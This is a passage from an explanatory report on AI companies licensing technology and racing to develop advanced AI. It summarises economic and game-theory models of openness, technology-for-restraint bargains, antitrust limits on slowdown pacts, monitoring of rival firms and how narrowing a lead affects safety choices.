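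The leader's defence is that the customer learns how to work with its model and would have to start again with another. It keeps the customer only if this experience is worth at least as much as what the new developer has learned from the open model. The best degree of openness therefore doesn't change steadily with the leader's strength:

- A leader whose customers gain little from experience could keep them only by restricting openness so much that it lost most of its current revenue. It gives up the next period instead, opens fully and charges a high price while it can.
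- With a moderate advantage, it restricts openness just enough to keep the customer and still charges a high price.
- With a strong advantage, it can afford to help the new developer. It opens more and cuts its price so that customers become attached sooner.

In one numerical example, the paper's formulas imply that openness falls from 100 percent of the maximum to about 21 percent when the leader begins to defend its position. Openness then rises slowly to 28 percent and jumps to 76 percent when the leader becomes strong enough to pursue growth. Xu and colleagues warn that a law requiring full openness could backfire in the last case. The leader would expect to lose its customer in the next period, so it would raise its price now, and the customer would invest less in its application.

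The two models can lead to different explanations of the same decision. Xu and colleagues interpret Meta's free release of its Llama models as the move of a company confident of its strength. In Mladenovic and colleagues' model, it could just as well be the move of a company that is behind. We can't tell which explanation is right from the release alone, and neither paper tests its model statistically against a range of companies. Xu and colleagues also hold the quality of models constant, so their results concern competition for customers and not the pace of research.

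### Leads that grow

How much a leader loses by licensing depends on what would otherwise happen to its lead. If followers would soon catch up anyway, it loses little. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models when a lead in advanced AI fades and when it compounds. It models two economic blocs and assumes AI can replace human labour completely, so its numbers don't apply to companies, but the mechanism might.

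The leader has better technology and also uses it more widely. Imitation and saturation shrink both gaps. At the same time, wider use teaches the leader how to improve its technology, and better technology encourages wider use. Let a and b be the rates at which the technology gap and the usage gap would shrink on their own, β the strength of learning from use, and ρ the effect of better technology on use. When neither computing hardware nor investment holds the leader back, the lead compounds if

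β × ρ > a × b

For example, if both gaps start equal, they might shrink by 14 percent a year on their own, which would halve them in about five years. If β and ρ are both 0.10, the gaps shrink by only 4 percent a year. If β and ρ are both 0.20, the gaps grow by 6 percent a year and double in under twelve years.

Whether a lead is shrinking or growing greatly affects the price of a licence. Suppose a lead is worth 1 a year in extra profit at first, profit changes in proportion to the gap, and the discount rate is 10 percent. A lead that shrinks by 4 percent a year is worth 7.1, and one that grows by 6 percent is worth 25, so a leader would want about three and a half times as much to give up the growing lead. The follower would also pay more to escape a growing gap. But where one dominant firm earns more than two equal competitors combined, the follower's offer still falls short of the leader's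 price, and the shortfall lasts longer when the gap is growing.

A lead can also compound if better AI directly speeds up AI research, or if the leader spends its extra income on computing hardware that its rival can't afford. METR's finding that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration makes the first possibility more plausible, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's lead is growing, because followers also use AI in their research.

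Sytsma counts licensing among the forces that close gaps. That fits a licence for weights or know-how, which lets the follower deploy and improve the technology on its own. But selling usage access could widen the leader's lead if learning from use is strong. The follower's customers would be using the leader's model on the leader's machines, so the revenue and much of the learning could go to the leader.

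## Sharing technology in exchange for restraint

The licences discussed so far leave the follower free to do any research it likes. A leader can also offer technology on condition that the follower stays out of a particular race. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model such bargains between two states competing over AI. They find that a bargain can hold without a court to enforce it, but in some cases the follower must be neither too close to the leader nor too far behind.

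Here the follower refrains from research that may still be worth doing, because it would otherwise lose all the technology that the leader would share later. In Gallini's model, the follower refrains because a licence makes its own research not worth the cost.

### What each side can do

Each player has a stock of knowledge, counted in units, and the leader starts some units ahead. In every period each player decides whether to do research. Research succeeds at random, and each discovery adds one unit to the player's stock.

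Both players are trying to reach "transformative AI", a breakthrough that lies at some unknown level of knowledge. Each discovery that no one has made before has the same chance of reaching it. The race ends when one player gets there, and in every later period that player receives a benefit while the other suffers a loss.

Knowledge also brings benefits during the race. In each period, a unit of knowledge gives the leader the basic benefit, α, if only the leader has it, and gives each player α/2 if both have it. Research can cause accidents, which hurt both players no matter who causes them, but a unit that the leader has already tried out and passed on carries no such risk.

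At the end of each period, the leading player chooses how much of its extra knowledge to give the other, from none to all of it. The table lists the model's quantities, with values from one of the paper's examples.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost of research per period | 1 |
| Chance that a period of research yields a discovery | 0.4 |
| Chance that a discovery at the frontier reaches transformative AI | 0.1 |
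| Basic benefit of a unit of knowledge per period (α) | 0.9 |
| Expected accident cost to each player, per period, from one player's research | 0.25 |
| Winner's benefit per period | 1 |
| Loser's loss per period | 4 |
| Value today of a payoff of 1 next period | 0.95 |

### The bargain

Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a discovery, it gives the follower one older unit of knowledge, so the gap stays the same. The leader doesn't share after the discovery that reaches transformative AI. If the leader withholds a unit it owes, or if the follower does any research, sharing stops and both firms race from then on.

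The leader is then certain to reach transformative AI first. The follower gives up its chance of winning but receives a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents. Real research doesn't come in equal units, so Stafford and Trager suggest that a leader could share everything it discovered before a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule.

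In the example, a permanent payoff of 1 per period, starting next period, is worth 19 today. Half the basic benefit of a unit is therefore worth 0.45 × 19 = 8.55. In each period of the bargain, the follower expects to lose 0.25 through the leader's accidents. With probability 0.36 the leader makes an ordinary discovery and shares a unit worth 8.55 to the follower. With probability 0.04 the leader reaches transformative AI, which costs the follower 4 × 19 = 76. Together these come to

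−0.25 + 0.36 × 8.55 − 0.04 × 76 = −0.212

The bargain continues with probability 0.96, and discounting reduces the weight on the next period to 0.96 × 0.95 = 0.912. The bargain is therefore worth −0.212/(1 − 0.912) = −2.4 to the follower, excluding income from knowledge it already has. The value is negative because the follower will eventually lose the race. But racing from a gap of 2 is worth even less, −4.7, so the follower accepts the bargain. From a gap of 1, racing is worth 1.7, so it refuses.

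The leader is tempted to break the bargain after each discovery, when it has to hand over an older unit. Keeping that unit is worth 8.55 but starts a race in which the leader is one unit further ahead than before. At a gap of 2, sharing is worth 35.3 to the leader and refusing is worth 34.5. At a gap of 3, refusing is worth 35.8, so the leader breaks the bargain.

| Gap | Follower's chance of winning a race | Follower's gain from staying out | Leader's gain from sharing as promised |
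|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 24% | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 17% | 5.8 | −0.5 |

Both players therefore cooperate only at a gap of 2, as Stafford and Trager report.

The bargain in this example barely delays transformative AI, which arrives after 25 periods on average, compared with 23.5 if the two race from a gap of 2. As long as one player is ahead, only its discoveries move the frontier, so the follower's research brings transformative AI sooner only if the follower catches up. But the bargain cuts both research costs and the expected number of accidents by nearly half, because the players do about 47 player-periods of research in the race and 25 under the bargain. In the model, a player either does research or doesn't. In practice, a leader that no longer fears being overtaken might also work more slowly, which would delay the breakthrough further.

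### Too close or too far behind

A large enough lead can prevent a race because the follower has too little hope of winning. Stafford and Trager call this the "Hopeless Laggard" effect and find that it depends on the basic benefit of knowledge, α.

A follower may be so far behind that it can't realistically win. In the example, each period of research then brings it 0.4 × 19 × α/2 = 3.8α on average and costs it 1.25, including the cost of its own accidents, so it gives up if α is below about 0.33.

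If α is higher, even this follower does research, and a race begins unless the leader shares. On average, a distant follower that races makes discoveries as often as the leader would have shared them. So the leader saves only about one unit by refusing to share, worth α/2 per period, and suffers the follower's accidents, which reduce its payoff by 0.25 per period. By the model's equations, the leader keeps sharing with a distant follower only if α is at most 0.5.

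When α is above 0.5, the leader is unwilling to share if the gap is large, and the follower is unwilling to stay out if the gap is small. A bargain is therefore possible only at gaps in between, if at all, which is the "Goldilocks" effect. The example, with α at 0.9, falls in this range. If α rises to 1.1, both players are more tempted to break the bargain, and there is no gap at which both would keep it.

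Higher stakes can make a bargain easier. If the loser of the race loses 1 per period instead of 4, the follower would accept a bargain even at a gap of 1. But the leader then has less to lose from a race, so it refuses to share at any gap. Stafford and Trager find that the Goldilocks effect occurs when discoveries are frequent, α is in a middle range, any one discovery is unlikely to reach transformative AI, and the stakes are high.

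If AI development works this way, companies almost level with the leader are poor candidates for a bargain, because they would rather try to win. Nobody knows how many of the model's steps a four-month gap represents, so we can't say whether that gap is too small for a bargain.

### Why cash may not work

A leader could instead pay the follower to stay out of the race. A single payment up front fails if no court can enforce the agreement, because the follower can take the money and race anyway. Regular payments are more promising, but the gap between the firms grows while the follower does no research, which can destroy the agreement.

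Suppose a follower would give up without being paid if it fell five units behind. The leader would then stop paying at a gap of five. At a gap of four, the follower knows that the leader's next discovery will end the payments. If it receives 1 per period and the leader makes a discovery every 2.5 periods on average, it can expect only about 2.5 more. If racing now is worth 3, it races. The leader foresees this and does not pay at a gap of four either. The same problem then arises at a gap of three, and so on, so the two never reach an agreement.

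Sharing technology avoids this because the gap stays constant. The follower can still race, so the leader always has a reason to keep its promise. Stafford and Trager find cases where sharing works and cash doesn't, mainly when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is far off. They also find cases where only cash works. If the leader in the example above made only one discovery every ten periods, the follower at a gap of four could expect about 10 in further payments and would keep its promise.

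Stafford and Trager also mention compensating a follower with access to the leader's AI systems, though they don't model this. It would probably have the same weakness as cash. A follower that only uses the leader's systems doesn't learn how to build them, so its threat to resume the race weakens and the leader can eventually cut it off. On this reasoning, a bargain that no court enforces has to transfer know-how or research results, which leaders guard most closely.

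### Cheating that the other side can't see

In the model so far, each player can see what the other does. Stafford and Trager also examine two versions in which one player cannot check on the other at all.

In one version, the follower can do research in secret, but it can't use its discoveries openly, and an accident would expose it. If the research goes badly, the follower still receives the leader's technology, so cheating has little downside beyond the cost of the research and the risk of an accident. In some cases the leader expects cheating and refuses to share. In others the follower does better by staying honest, for example when transformative AI is far off or accidents are frequent or damaging.

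In the other version, the follower can't see the leader's discoveries. The leader promises to transfer one unit at fixed intervals, whether or not it has discovered anything. This bargain can hold, but bad luck can end it. Suppose the leader starts two units ahead and must transfer one unit every three periods. If it discovers nothing in the first nine periods (a probability of about 1 percent in the example), it has nothing left to give at the third transfer. Because the follower can't tell this from cheating, the race resumes.

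Stafford and Trager argue that large-scale cheating would be hard to hide because it requires hiring and equipment. This argument is more convincing for training a large AI model than for finding a better method. They also point out that a little undetected cheating could help, because it makes followers more willing to sign.

### The nuclear comparison

The paper's title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and inspects them for signs of weapons work. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and in return gain access to civilian technology. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that the number of nuclear-armed states could rise greatly within a decade. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them.

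Stafford and Trager use the negotiations over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to illustrate the Goldilocks effect. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that it should stop nuclear weapons technology from spreading, but their draft offered other countries little in return. Several of the countries that objected could have built a bomb within about a decade. The superpowers therefore added guarantees, and Article IV of the treaty commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for peaceful uses. The superpowers worried that the objectors could build a bomb, but most objectors were still far enough from one to prefer the treaty.

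The political scientist Dane Swango disputes this account, arguing that the United States had not committed itself to helping the treaty's members and was willing to share nuclear technology with some countries outside it. Stafford and Trager reply that, whatever the US intended, the promise of civilian technology was essential in persuading other countries to accept the treaty. Security guarantees from nuclear-armed allies also gave some countries a reason to do without nuclear weapons.

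A more serious objection is that civilian aid may have spread the ability to build weapons. Stafford and Trager cite studies by Kroenig, by Fuhrmann, and by Brown and Kaplow suggesting that countries receiving nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue weapons and eventually acquire them. Countries that already wanted a bomb may have sought more aid, so the aid may not have caused all of the increase. Fuhrmann also finds that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most major suppliers began to require non-proliferation commitments in return for aid, and Gibbons finds that this persuaded some countries to join the treaty.

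This objection is probably stronger for AI. A power station and a bomb draw on some of the same knowledge, but they are different things, and inspectors can look for the difference. A method that improves an ordinary AI model may also be a step towards transformative AI. In the model, every unit of technology the leader shares moves the follower closer to transformative AI, so a follower that later breaks its promise starts from a higher level than it would have reached by doing nothing.

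The nuclear case supports another part of the model more clearly. The IAEA also shares experience with other countries in preventing reactor accidents and securing fuel against theft, which lowers their risks. An AI leader could likewise share a technology along with what it has learned about operating it safely.

### Bargains between companies

Unlike states, companies can sign contracts that a court will enforce, which removes much of the difficulty in the example. At the time of signing, the leader expects to gain from the bargain at every gap. Large gaps are a problem only because the leader is later tempted to stop sharing, and a court could hold it to its promise. At a gap of 1, the leader gains 16.6 by signing and the follower loses 4.1, so the leader could compensate the follower with a single payment of, say, 8, if a court would then stop the follower from racing.

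Companies have agreed to such terms. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, for example, barred Microsoft until 2025 from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own. But competition law often forbids companies to pay a rival not to compete, and courts don't enforce illegal contracts. A bargain that suits both companies can deprive their customers of a better or cheaper product. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that their model leaves out the effects on third parties.

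In the United States, the main rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, including those whose only purpose is to divide markets or restrict output, but if a restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, they weigh its benefits against its harm to competition.

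Two Supreme Court cases show how this applies to paid restraint. In Palmer v. BRG of Georgia (1990), a bar exam course provider licensed its materials to a competitor, and each promised to stay out of the other's territory. The court held the agreement unlawful on its face, even though it included a genuine licence. In FTC v. Actavis (2013), a drug company paid potential competitors to delay their generic versions. The court held that such payments can be illegal even when they settle a patent dispute, but that judges must weigh their effects case by case.

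A technology-sharing bargain between AI companies would also include a genuine licence, so the companies' lawyers would argue for the more lenient test. But the follower's promise to stay out is the main purpose of the deal rather than a side effect of working together. Holland & Knight thinks a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement whose only purpose is to restrict output. Leaving the bargain unwritten wouldn't exempt the companies, because the Sherman Act covers conspiracies as well as contracts.

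There is little official guidance on such deals. Under guidelines from 2000, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) generally left collaborations alone if the participants together held no more than 20 percent of the market, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*. The agencies withdrew those guidelines in December 2024. In February 2026 they asked the public whether new guidance should cover topics including joint licensing and "conditional dealing with competitors", a term that fits technology-sharing deals well.

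In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down together and asked for a narrow waiver of competition law for certain safety conversations. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* finds that officials are more relaxed about companies sharing information on threats and vulnerabilities, while agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases carry more legal risk. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance, but private parties can still sue whatever the department decides.

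On 18 September, four consumers filed such a lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow development, Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They rely almost entirely on public statements, and treat the discussion of a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. Six technology executives signed a White House accord later that month, but it doesn't settle the legal question. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls and outside audits, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

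European law is no more favorable to such agreements. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty specifically bans agreements that limit or control technical development. It allows exceptions for agreements that promote progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, provided that the restrictions are indispensable and enough competition remains. A follower's promise to do no research at all would be hard to defend under those conditions. The EU's competition chief has also argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* (September 2026).

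A technology-sharing bargain is therefore easier to arrange between governments, as in the original model, or between companies with a government's explicit approval.

### When both sides have to slow down

Amodei's proposal would slow all the leading companies, whereas a technology-sharing bargain restrains only the follower. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two firms would slow down together without government intervention. Each firm chooses how fast to advance its technology, up to a maximum speed. Safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. While the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster could occur that would end both firms' profits.

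Suppose that, at full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 20 percent a year and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 10 percent. Safety research moves at half of full speed. To keep the example simple, the risk of disaster is the same however far ahead of safety research the firms are. The model then gives three cases:

- If the risk is below 5 percent a year, the firms race. Racing together raises their profits faster than the danger reduces their expected value.
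- If the risk is between 5 and 10 percent, both would prefer to keep pace with safety research, but each would still race against a rival that always races. Either outcome can sustain itself.
- If the risk is above 10 percent, keeping pace can sustain itself and a race between firms that never slow down can't, because a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival didn't.

A licence does little for safety in a model where only the more advanced firm creates danger, because the follower can catch up harmlessly while the leader keeps pace with safety research. Giving the follower the missing technology would only end the leader's advantage sooner. In Stafford and Trager's model, the follower's own research causes accidents, so sharing reduces the danger. The safety case for a technology-sharing bargain therefore depends partly on whether catching up is itself dangerous. A smaller gap may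 also change how careful each firm is, which neither model includes.

Restraint becomes harder when firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a rival sees a new model only when its developer deploys it. A firm that cheats can then build a lead before the other responds. In the example, with a discount rate of 30 percent and a disaster risk of 6 percent a year, the firms can sustain a slower pace only if the delay before the rival responds is no more than about ten and a half months. With a risk of 9 percent, they can tolerate a delay of about six years, because the higher risk makes racing less attractive even to a firm that isn't caught.

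AI companies keep strong models unreleased for months, so this kind of delay could matter when the danger seems moderate. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay. Anthropic has committed to admitting such evaluators without waiting for an industry-wide agreement, according to Holland & Knight.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model, in which firms can stop for good but can't slow down. Past a certain point, each firm would rather stop, provided its rival stops too. If each sees immediately when the other has stopped, neither goes beyond that point. If firms learn this only after a long delay, the first to stop falls behind while its rival continues to create danger, so both may race until there is a disaster.

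With steady growth and a constant risk of disaster, a firm gains by stopping first only if the average delay before its rival notices is shorter than

(h − a + b) / (r × a)

where h is the rate at which disaster strikes, a is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, b is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and r is the discount rate. With the paper's values (h = 1, a = 0.5, b = 0.25 and r = 0.1), the limit is 15 units of time. If h is only 0.6, it falls to 7. A less dangerous technology thus needs faster monitoring, as in the other model.

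This assumes that each firm trusts the other to stop once it sees the news. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival might never stop, and find that faster monitoring can then make agreement harder. Suppose each firm sees only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop, with the other values unchanged:

- If news takes longer than about 2.3 units of time on average, waiting for proof is too dangerous, so two willing firms can both stop on an agreed date.
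- If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3, waiting for proof is cheap enough that each firm would rather let the other go first. News is still too slow to make going first worthwhile, so both race.
- If it takes less than about 0.6, a firm can afford to stop first, because a willing rival will follow quickly.

Modest improvements in monitoring could therefore undo an agreement between AI companies that barely trust each other, unless the companies also become more confident that their rivals will stop.

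## How a smaller gap affects safety

A licence that narrows the gap can make the leader less careful, because it has less time to take precautions before the follower catches up. It can also make the follower more careful, because a firm that is less far behind has less reason to gamble. There is a formal model of each effect, and the two models have opposite implications for whether helping a follower catch up is dangerous.

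### A thinner margin for the leader

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race as a single contest. Each developer has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a developer down, so its score is c − s, and the developer with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

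A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − e to a developer, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a developer doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the developers know each other's capabilities, and let Δ be the gap between the leader and the follower. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can match its score only by lowering its own safety to s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower holds back as long as

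s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s

which rearranges to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses

s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is larger than e

The leader can use its lead to take more safety precautions. With a gap of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety level is 0.5. If a licence halves the gap to 0.2, the leader's safety level falls to 0.25, and the probability of disaster rises from 50 to 75 percent. A licence that halved a gap of 2 would not reduce safety, because the remaining gap of 1 would still be larger than the enmity of 0.8.

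This derivation uses the follower's enmity, because the follower's temptation to cut corners limits how careful the leader can be. Giving the follower a stake in the leader's success could therefore make up for some of the lost margin. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, study a related idea, in which developers promise in advance to donate part of their profits to good causes if they win. Suppose they pledge half, and each values donated money at 60 percent of money it keeps. By the paper's formula, enmity of 0.8 then has the same effect as enmity of 0.5, and the leader's safety level after the licence is 0.4 instead of 0.25. Giving the follower a share of the leader's profits should have a similar effect. Paying for the licence with shares in the follower wouldn't, because those give the leader a stake in the follower's success.

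A licence that brings in another capable developer also shrinks the leader's margin. Armstrong and colleagues model a race in which each developer's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. With n developers, the average gap between the top two is μ/(n + 1). If μ is 0.6 and enmity is 0.8, the average probability of disaster is 75 percent with two developers and 81 percent with three.

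### A follower with less reason to gamble

In that model, the follower always loses, and helping it learn more never makes its technology safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) drops both assumptions. In the paper's model, two states compete to deploy a powerful technology, and each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period, each state can wait or deploy a version of the technology, and has a fixed chance of moving up a level.

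A player using a more powerful version of the technology is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both sides. The same version is safer when the player using it knows more, and a player at level 3 can win without any danger. A follower that wants to compete immediately must therefore use technology it barely understands. If it catches up, it can achieve the same performance more safely.

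In this example, with numbers chosen from the range the model allows, the follower is at level 1 and the leader is at level 2. When the follower gets an opportunity to use its best technology, it has a 3 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster. At level 2, it could use an equally powerful version with a 13 percent chance of winning and a 1 percent chance of disaster. Each player has a 10 percent chance of moving up a level in each period. The table gives the probability that the race eventually ends in disaster.

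| Enmity | Follower one level behind | Follower level with the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.2% | 4.6% |
| 0.95 | 29% | 4.6% |

At an enmity of 0.95, losing is almost as bad as a disaster, so the follower takes risks to avoid losing. Helping it catch up cuts the risk of disaster by more than four fifths. At an enmity of 0.2, both players wait while one is ahead, and the leader often reaches level 3 before either deploys anything dangerous. If the follower catches up first, each player worries more about being beaten and deploys a version it doesn't fully understand, which doubles the risk of disaster.

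Closing only part of a gap can be worse than leaving it alone or closing it completely. Stafford and colleagues find that the follower's gamble is the greater danger when enmity is high and the less advanced technology still has a decent chance of winning. A follower with no realistic chance is harmless. In the example, a leader with no rival would wait for level 3, and the risk would be zero. At high enmity, a licence that moved a hopeless follower to one level behind the leader would raise the risk from zero to 29 percent. A second licence that let the follower catch up with the leader would lower the risk to 4.6 percent.

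This model holds the speed of research fixed, so it leaves out the extra effort that firms make when they are level in Grossman and Shapiro's race. If both sides learn faster after a licence, they also reach the safe level sooner, but they may have less time for the safety work that makes that level safe.

In both models, a licence meets the joint profit condition exactly when it makes a disaster less likely. The prize is fixed and one player wins it unless there is a disaster, so the players' combined payoff depends only on the risk. In the high-enmity example, where each player loses 1 in a disaster, letting the follower draw level lowers the leader's payoff by 0.07 and raises the follower's by 0.32, so some fee would leave both better off. In the earlier example, where halving the gap raised the risk to 75 percent, the combined payoff falls from 0.6 to 0.3, so no fee could leave both better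 off.

Real companies also license for revenue, and much of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. They may therefore agree to a licence that makes the race more dangerous.

### An experiment with safe and unsafe choices

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave when they are ahead or behind in a race. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

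Participants played in pairs, each in the role of a company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward by 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward by 1.5 steps and usually paid more right away. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of ending the game. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

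The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent instead of 60 percent, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, which they measured with a separate gamble, to predict their choices, but it didn't. After seeing the first results, they added the 10 percent group, which chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, a small to moderate difference.

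The findings about position in the race come from exploratory analyses. The clearest is that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so, with odds about 2.4 times as high in a model without interactions between the predictors. This is consistent with carelessness spreading between rivals, but the researchers warn that it doesn't establish cause and effect, because each choice also depends on everything that happened earlier in the game.

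The evidence that falling behind makes people less careful is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 26 percent (p = 0.048). When the model didn't adjust for the player's first choice, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113). If the player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. In the model without interactions, players who were further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

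The experiment also doesn't directly test the effect of a licence. No player received technology from a rival, and a setback hurt only the winner, whereas disasters in the theoretical models hurt everyone. A closer test would move some followers forward halfway through the game and compare both players' choices with those in pairs where the gap stayed the same.

### What negotiating a licence reveals

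Two companies that negotiate a licence learn something about the gap even if they never sign. That can change how careful they are.

If each developer knows only its own capability, the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model can't adjust its safety level to the actual gap. With two developers, it chooses s = c/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1, where c is its capability and e is the enmity between developers. A leader with a capability of 1 and enmity of 0.8 chooses 0.56. If negotiations then reveal both developers' capabilities, the leader raises its safety level to 0.75 if the gap is 0.6, but cuts it to 0.25 if the gap is only 0.2. In this example, the negotiations alone make the race safer if the gap is larger than about 0.44 and more dangerous if it is smaller, even if no technology is licensed.

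Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to this model. A developer that performs better is more likely to win but no longer certain to. If k₁ and k₂ are the two developers' scores, the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

The number m measures how decisive a small advantage is. With a lead of 0.1, a developer wins 65 percent of the time if m is 6 and 88 percent if m is 20. In a simulation with enmity of 0.9, letting both sides know each other's capabilities makes the race safer on average if m is below about 6 and more dangerous if m is above that.

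When luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains little even for closely matched rivals, so learning how close they are does less harm. Weak followers that learn they are far behind still compete less. When a small advantage almost guarantees victory, firms that learn a rival is close race to cut safety.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low in early or unfamiliar research and high when the remaining steps are well understood. Talks about an exploratory finding should therefore be less dangerous than talks about the methods behind the next release. Leading firms in Erkal and Minehart's model are also more willing to share early findings, though for commercial reasons.

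The missile race of the 1950s illustrates how ignorance of a rival's progress can intensify a race. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959, so the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviets had only 4. Accurate information can also intensify a race. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed that the Soviet satellite programme was further along than President Eisenhower had thought, and he gave the delayed American programme higher priority. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it.

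A trailing firm learns little about the gap from negotiating a licence for an AI model that is already open to ordinary customers, because it can test that model itself. It learns more from talks about unreleased models or research methods.

### The prize and the number of racers

A smaller gap matters partly because it changes how much a developer gains from going faster. Gan estimates how much of the haste in an AI race comes from competition for the prize. Gan's model covers the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

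The companies in Gan's model hurry because they prefer earlier income, want to beat each other to the prize, and ignore the danger their own research poses to the others. The table compares three companies in three scenarios: they race, they face the same danger but their chance of the prize doesn't depend on speed, or they must all follow the rule that is best for them jointly.

| Situation | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
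|---|---|---|---|
| Racing for the prize | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but only 39 percent if the companies first start counting all the danger from their own research. The order matters because a company that counts only a third of that danger responds three times as strongly to every reward for speed as one that counts all of it. The two results average 65 percent, or 44 percent if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

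These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Gan assumes that racing companies put half of their computing power into capability research, then calculates how strong the contest must be to explain that share. The calculation shows that a desire for early income and neglect of others' losses can't explain such a fast race on their own, but it doesn't measure how strong the contest is in the real industry.

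The companies in Gan's model start level, but its contest formula gives a rough idea of what a gap does. Each month of head start raises a company's odds of winning the prize against a rival by about 8 percent, so a company a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time. If the leader went a month faster, its better odds of the prize would raise the expected value of its position by about 2.1 percent. A rival that did the same would gain 2.3 percent. If a licence brought all three level, each would gain 2.5 percent from going a month faster. Closing the gap would therefore strengthen the leader's incentive to hurry by about a fifth. The effect is much weaker than in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because arriving first in Gan's model helps but doesn't guarantee the prize.

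Licensing one model still lets the companies compete to build the next one, whereas immediately publishing every finding would end that competition.

A licence can also add a competitor by keeping a follower in the race that would otherwise have quit, as in Grossman and Shapiro's model. In Gan's baseline, the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing companies, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. Gan assumes that each new company brings its own computing power. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead divide a fixed amount of resources among firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. They also find that adding firms raises the risk, because the industry then puts a larger share of its resources into speed and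 a smaller share into safety.

In their model, a firm that achieves AGI can expect to benefit only if the number of firms is below a critical threshold. Above that threshold, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value, presumably because each would rather take the risk itself than leave AGI to an equally careless rival.

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the danger reverses at the critical number of firms. Know-how that makes research cheaper is similar to extra resources, so licensing it may make AGI safer in a race with few firms and more dangerous in one with many, or the reverse.

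### When closing the gap is dangerous

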